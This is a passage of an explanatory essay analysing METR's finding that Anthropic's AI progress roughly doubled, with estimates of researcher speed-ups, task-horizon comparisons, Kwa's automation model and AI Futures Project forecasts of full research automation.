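Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capabilities and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies began releasing these models in 2024, so METR's baseline period already includes much of their effect. A similar discovery in late 2025 could still explain part of the recent doubling.

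Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. It also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

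METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time and that its chief executive had called on the industry to slow down. Investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress, but people worried about AI might see it as a reason to regulate the company. So it isn't obvious whether Anthropic would have wanted to push the result up or down.

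METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". The acceleration therefore came before full research automation, as expected from the formula.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as roughly a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. In April 2026, the company said it was well short of this, and that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. In August, its public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered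 it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

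In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks the company already has. The remaining doubt is mostly about what the threshold refers to, since Anthropic's policy covers overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, on which AI has improved fastest.

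The doubling surprised some people who follow AI progress closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz had expected one, and argued that anyone now revising their views substantially must have misjudged the earlier evidence.

### How much faster the researchers must be

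If Cotra is right about how labor turns into progress, Anthropic's researchers have sped up by much more than a factor of two. If algorithms account for a share a of normal progress and training compute keeps growing at its usual pace, algorithmic progress has to run 1 + 1/a times as fast to double total progress. That is 3 times if a is one half, and 2.5 times if a is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for algorithmic progress because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. If labor and experiments matter equally, researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to reach that range.

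Cotra thinks the current figure may be closer to 10. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work, and the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. A tenfold gain in this sense is like researchers thinking, reading, writing and talking ten times as fast. That is worth more than giving each researcher nine assistants, because ten people can't do one person's thinking in a tenth of the time.

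Anthropic's staff informally estimated a similar figure, about 12 times. But people can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers were less used to working with AI than Anthropic's staff are now, but if the staff also overestimated, the true figure would be below 12.

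Kwa used Greenblatt's formula to calculate a lower estimate, that research would run twice as fast if labor ran 3.5 times as fast. This leaves out progress from bigger training runs. If algorithms account for 60% of progress, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate. By the same formula, labor would then have to run about 6 times as fast, which is within Cotra's range of 4 to 9.

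Even these numbers would have looked very high a few months earlier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to a survey of the company's staff in spring 2026, considered a fourfold labor speed-up very unlikely and said it would "radically shorten" the author's forecast. Kwa's July estimate was about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and a little over 3 if AI also sped up other work by 30%. Reaching 10 by October would have taken an enormous improvement. It seems more likely that some of the measured acceleration has another cause, that labor matters more than Cotra assumes, or that Kwa's estimate was too low.

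In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If this is a share of working hours, and Claude did its part almost instantly but didn't help with the rest, the labor would get done only 1.35 times as fast. For a fourfold speed-up, people would also have to do the remaining 74% about three times as fast, and for a tenfold speed-up, more than seven times as fast.

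So most of the gain must come from work that people still lead. Claude may write a project's code and analyze its results while a researcher makes the main decisions. A task horizon is a poor measure of this kind of help, because it only covers tasks that the AI completes alone.

### Comparing the speed-up with the horizon

When METR reported the twofold acceleration, the best public models had a 50% horizon of about one work week on its suite. A year earlier, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. The horizon doubled nearly four times while METR was measuring the acceleration, so no single horizon corresponds to the estimate of twofold progress.

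The hypothetical team would progress about 1.3 times as fast if AI could do all its tasks of up to a week. The acceleration at Anthropic is larger than you would expect from that figure, and the gap looks wider if company work is much harder than METR's tasks. At OpenAI, a one-week horizon on METR's suite corresponded to only two or three hours on internal research, which would put AI well below the first row of the table.

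Several things could explain this. Anthropic's researchers have stronger models than the public does. AI companies also use their models with far more computing power, roughly 10,000 times more according to Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes. This lets a company run many attempts at a task and keep the best one, if it can tell which is best. Its researchers can also divide a project and check the pieces, which lets them use agents with much shorter horizons. Finally, the division of hours in the example is invented, and the same horizon would produce a larger speed-up if more of Anthropic's work consists of short tasks than the example assumes.

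If METR's estimate is right, AI research can speed up noticeably before public models reach a measured horizon of one month. But the comparison is weak evidence about the threshold for full automation, because you can't infer from a doubling how many of the longest tasks remain or how hard they are.

This one case also doesn't give a general conversion from horizon to speed-up. Other companies whose models have similar horizons may use them less effectively, or have too little computing power to test the models' ideas.

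Horizons don't provide much independent confirmation of the doubling, either. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months is almost twice as fast. But METR compared Anthropic's progress with a later period. In December 2025, Kokotajlo was already using a recent doubling time of about four months, and 3.6 months is only 11% faster. Horizons for public models might miss an acceleration mostly visible inside Anthropic, or the change might be too small to detect with such uncertain measurements. Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure", in the words of their November update's title.

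### A forecast that leaves out horizons

Thomas Kwa's February 2026 model for METR maps capabilities directly to the fraction f of research that AI can automate. It uses the limit 1/(1 − f) for the labor speed-up and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

The fraction f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

f = σ(v × (log E − log E₅₀))

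E is the effective compute of the best AI, E₅₀ is the amount needed to automate half of the work, and v sets how quickly automation rises. The logarithms are natural. METR uses the same kind of curve for horizons, but this one gives the share of research AI can do instead of its chance of completing a task.

Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, so AI made labor 1.3 to 2 times as fast. Going from 50% to 73% automation would take 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. Kwa also assumed that algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year.

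A rough calculation of the date starts with f at 37.5% and assumes that going from 50% to 73% takes a 17-fold increase. Both values are near the middle of Kwa's ranges. A 17-fold increase adds 1 to the number inside σ, so a year's 13-fold increase adds 0.9. The number has to rise from −0.5 (37.5%) to 4.6 (99%), which takes a little under six years, until late 2031. The full model gives a similar date, though it also includes faster progress from automation and slower growth in computing power and staff after 2029.

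Kwa assumed that AI never automates everything, that people can't make up for a slow task by doing more of another, and that research taste isn't a separate skill that could speed progress further. These assumptions delay the date, but Kwa still expected research output to be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

Kwa avoided using task horizons because they are too poorly defined to show how sharply their growth might accelerate. Different assumptions about that acceleration can move the AI Futures Model's date by two decades. Kwa thought estimates of how much AI speeds up research were more direct, and expected even rough ones to give a narrower range.

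But forecasts that don't use horizons may not be any more precise. The starting value of f came from educated guesses and from asking people, and the speed of automation is even less certain. In the same rough calculation, the time to reach 99% is three years if the increase from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 times as much effective compute, and more than eight years if it takes 67 times as much. That difference of more than five years is larger than the delay from raising the required horizon from one month to 125 years, which is a little over three years if horizons double every 3.6 months. Forecasts that use horizons also depend on whether horizon growth will accelerate, which is uncertain, but leaving horizons out doesn't remove most of the uncertainty about the date.

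One of Kwa's suggestions for measuring the speed of automation is to estimate how research divides into tasks of different lengths, then apply task horizons with a correction for real work. This is the calculation in the first table, and it needs the same conversion from benchmark hours to real ones.

The evidence since February suggests that the middle of Kwa's ranges was too low. In the rough calculation, f would have reached about 56% by November, giving a labor speed-up of 2.3. This is well below the 4 to 10 that Cotra infers from METR's assessment. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Kwa's is like having more researchers and Cotra's is like having faster ones, which is harder to achieve.

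### Forecasts after METR's assessment

METR's assessment changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than any other evidence. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts were only slightly earlier than before. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group uses that milestone to mark full research automation.

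Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected this milestone in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is about what you get if AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. The AI 2027 scenario reached this speedup five months later than METR's estimate implies.

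Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of the labor speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend growth in the speed-up gained per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
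| Tom Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The simple extrapolations don't require choosing a task horizon for automation, so they avoid the disagreement over whether the threshold is one year or 125 years. But the methods draw on much of the same information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic's recent progress has another cause or its staff overestimate their productivity, several of the dates would be wrong together. Davidson's model also assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone, which is one of the main points in dispute.

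The February date comes from keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate. In the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the agents' poor results on open-ended research. The date moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because that speed-up implies slower growth than is typical of the simulations that match only the November figure.

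The uncertainty in METR's estimate also makes a large difference. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the change, AI alone would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast, which is what Greenblatt had expected for 2026. Lifland and colleagues published the forecasts quickly because they considered them urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors. They examined several possible reasons their earlier model was wrong, but could not reach strong conclusions.
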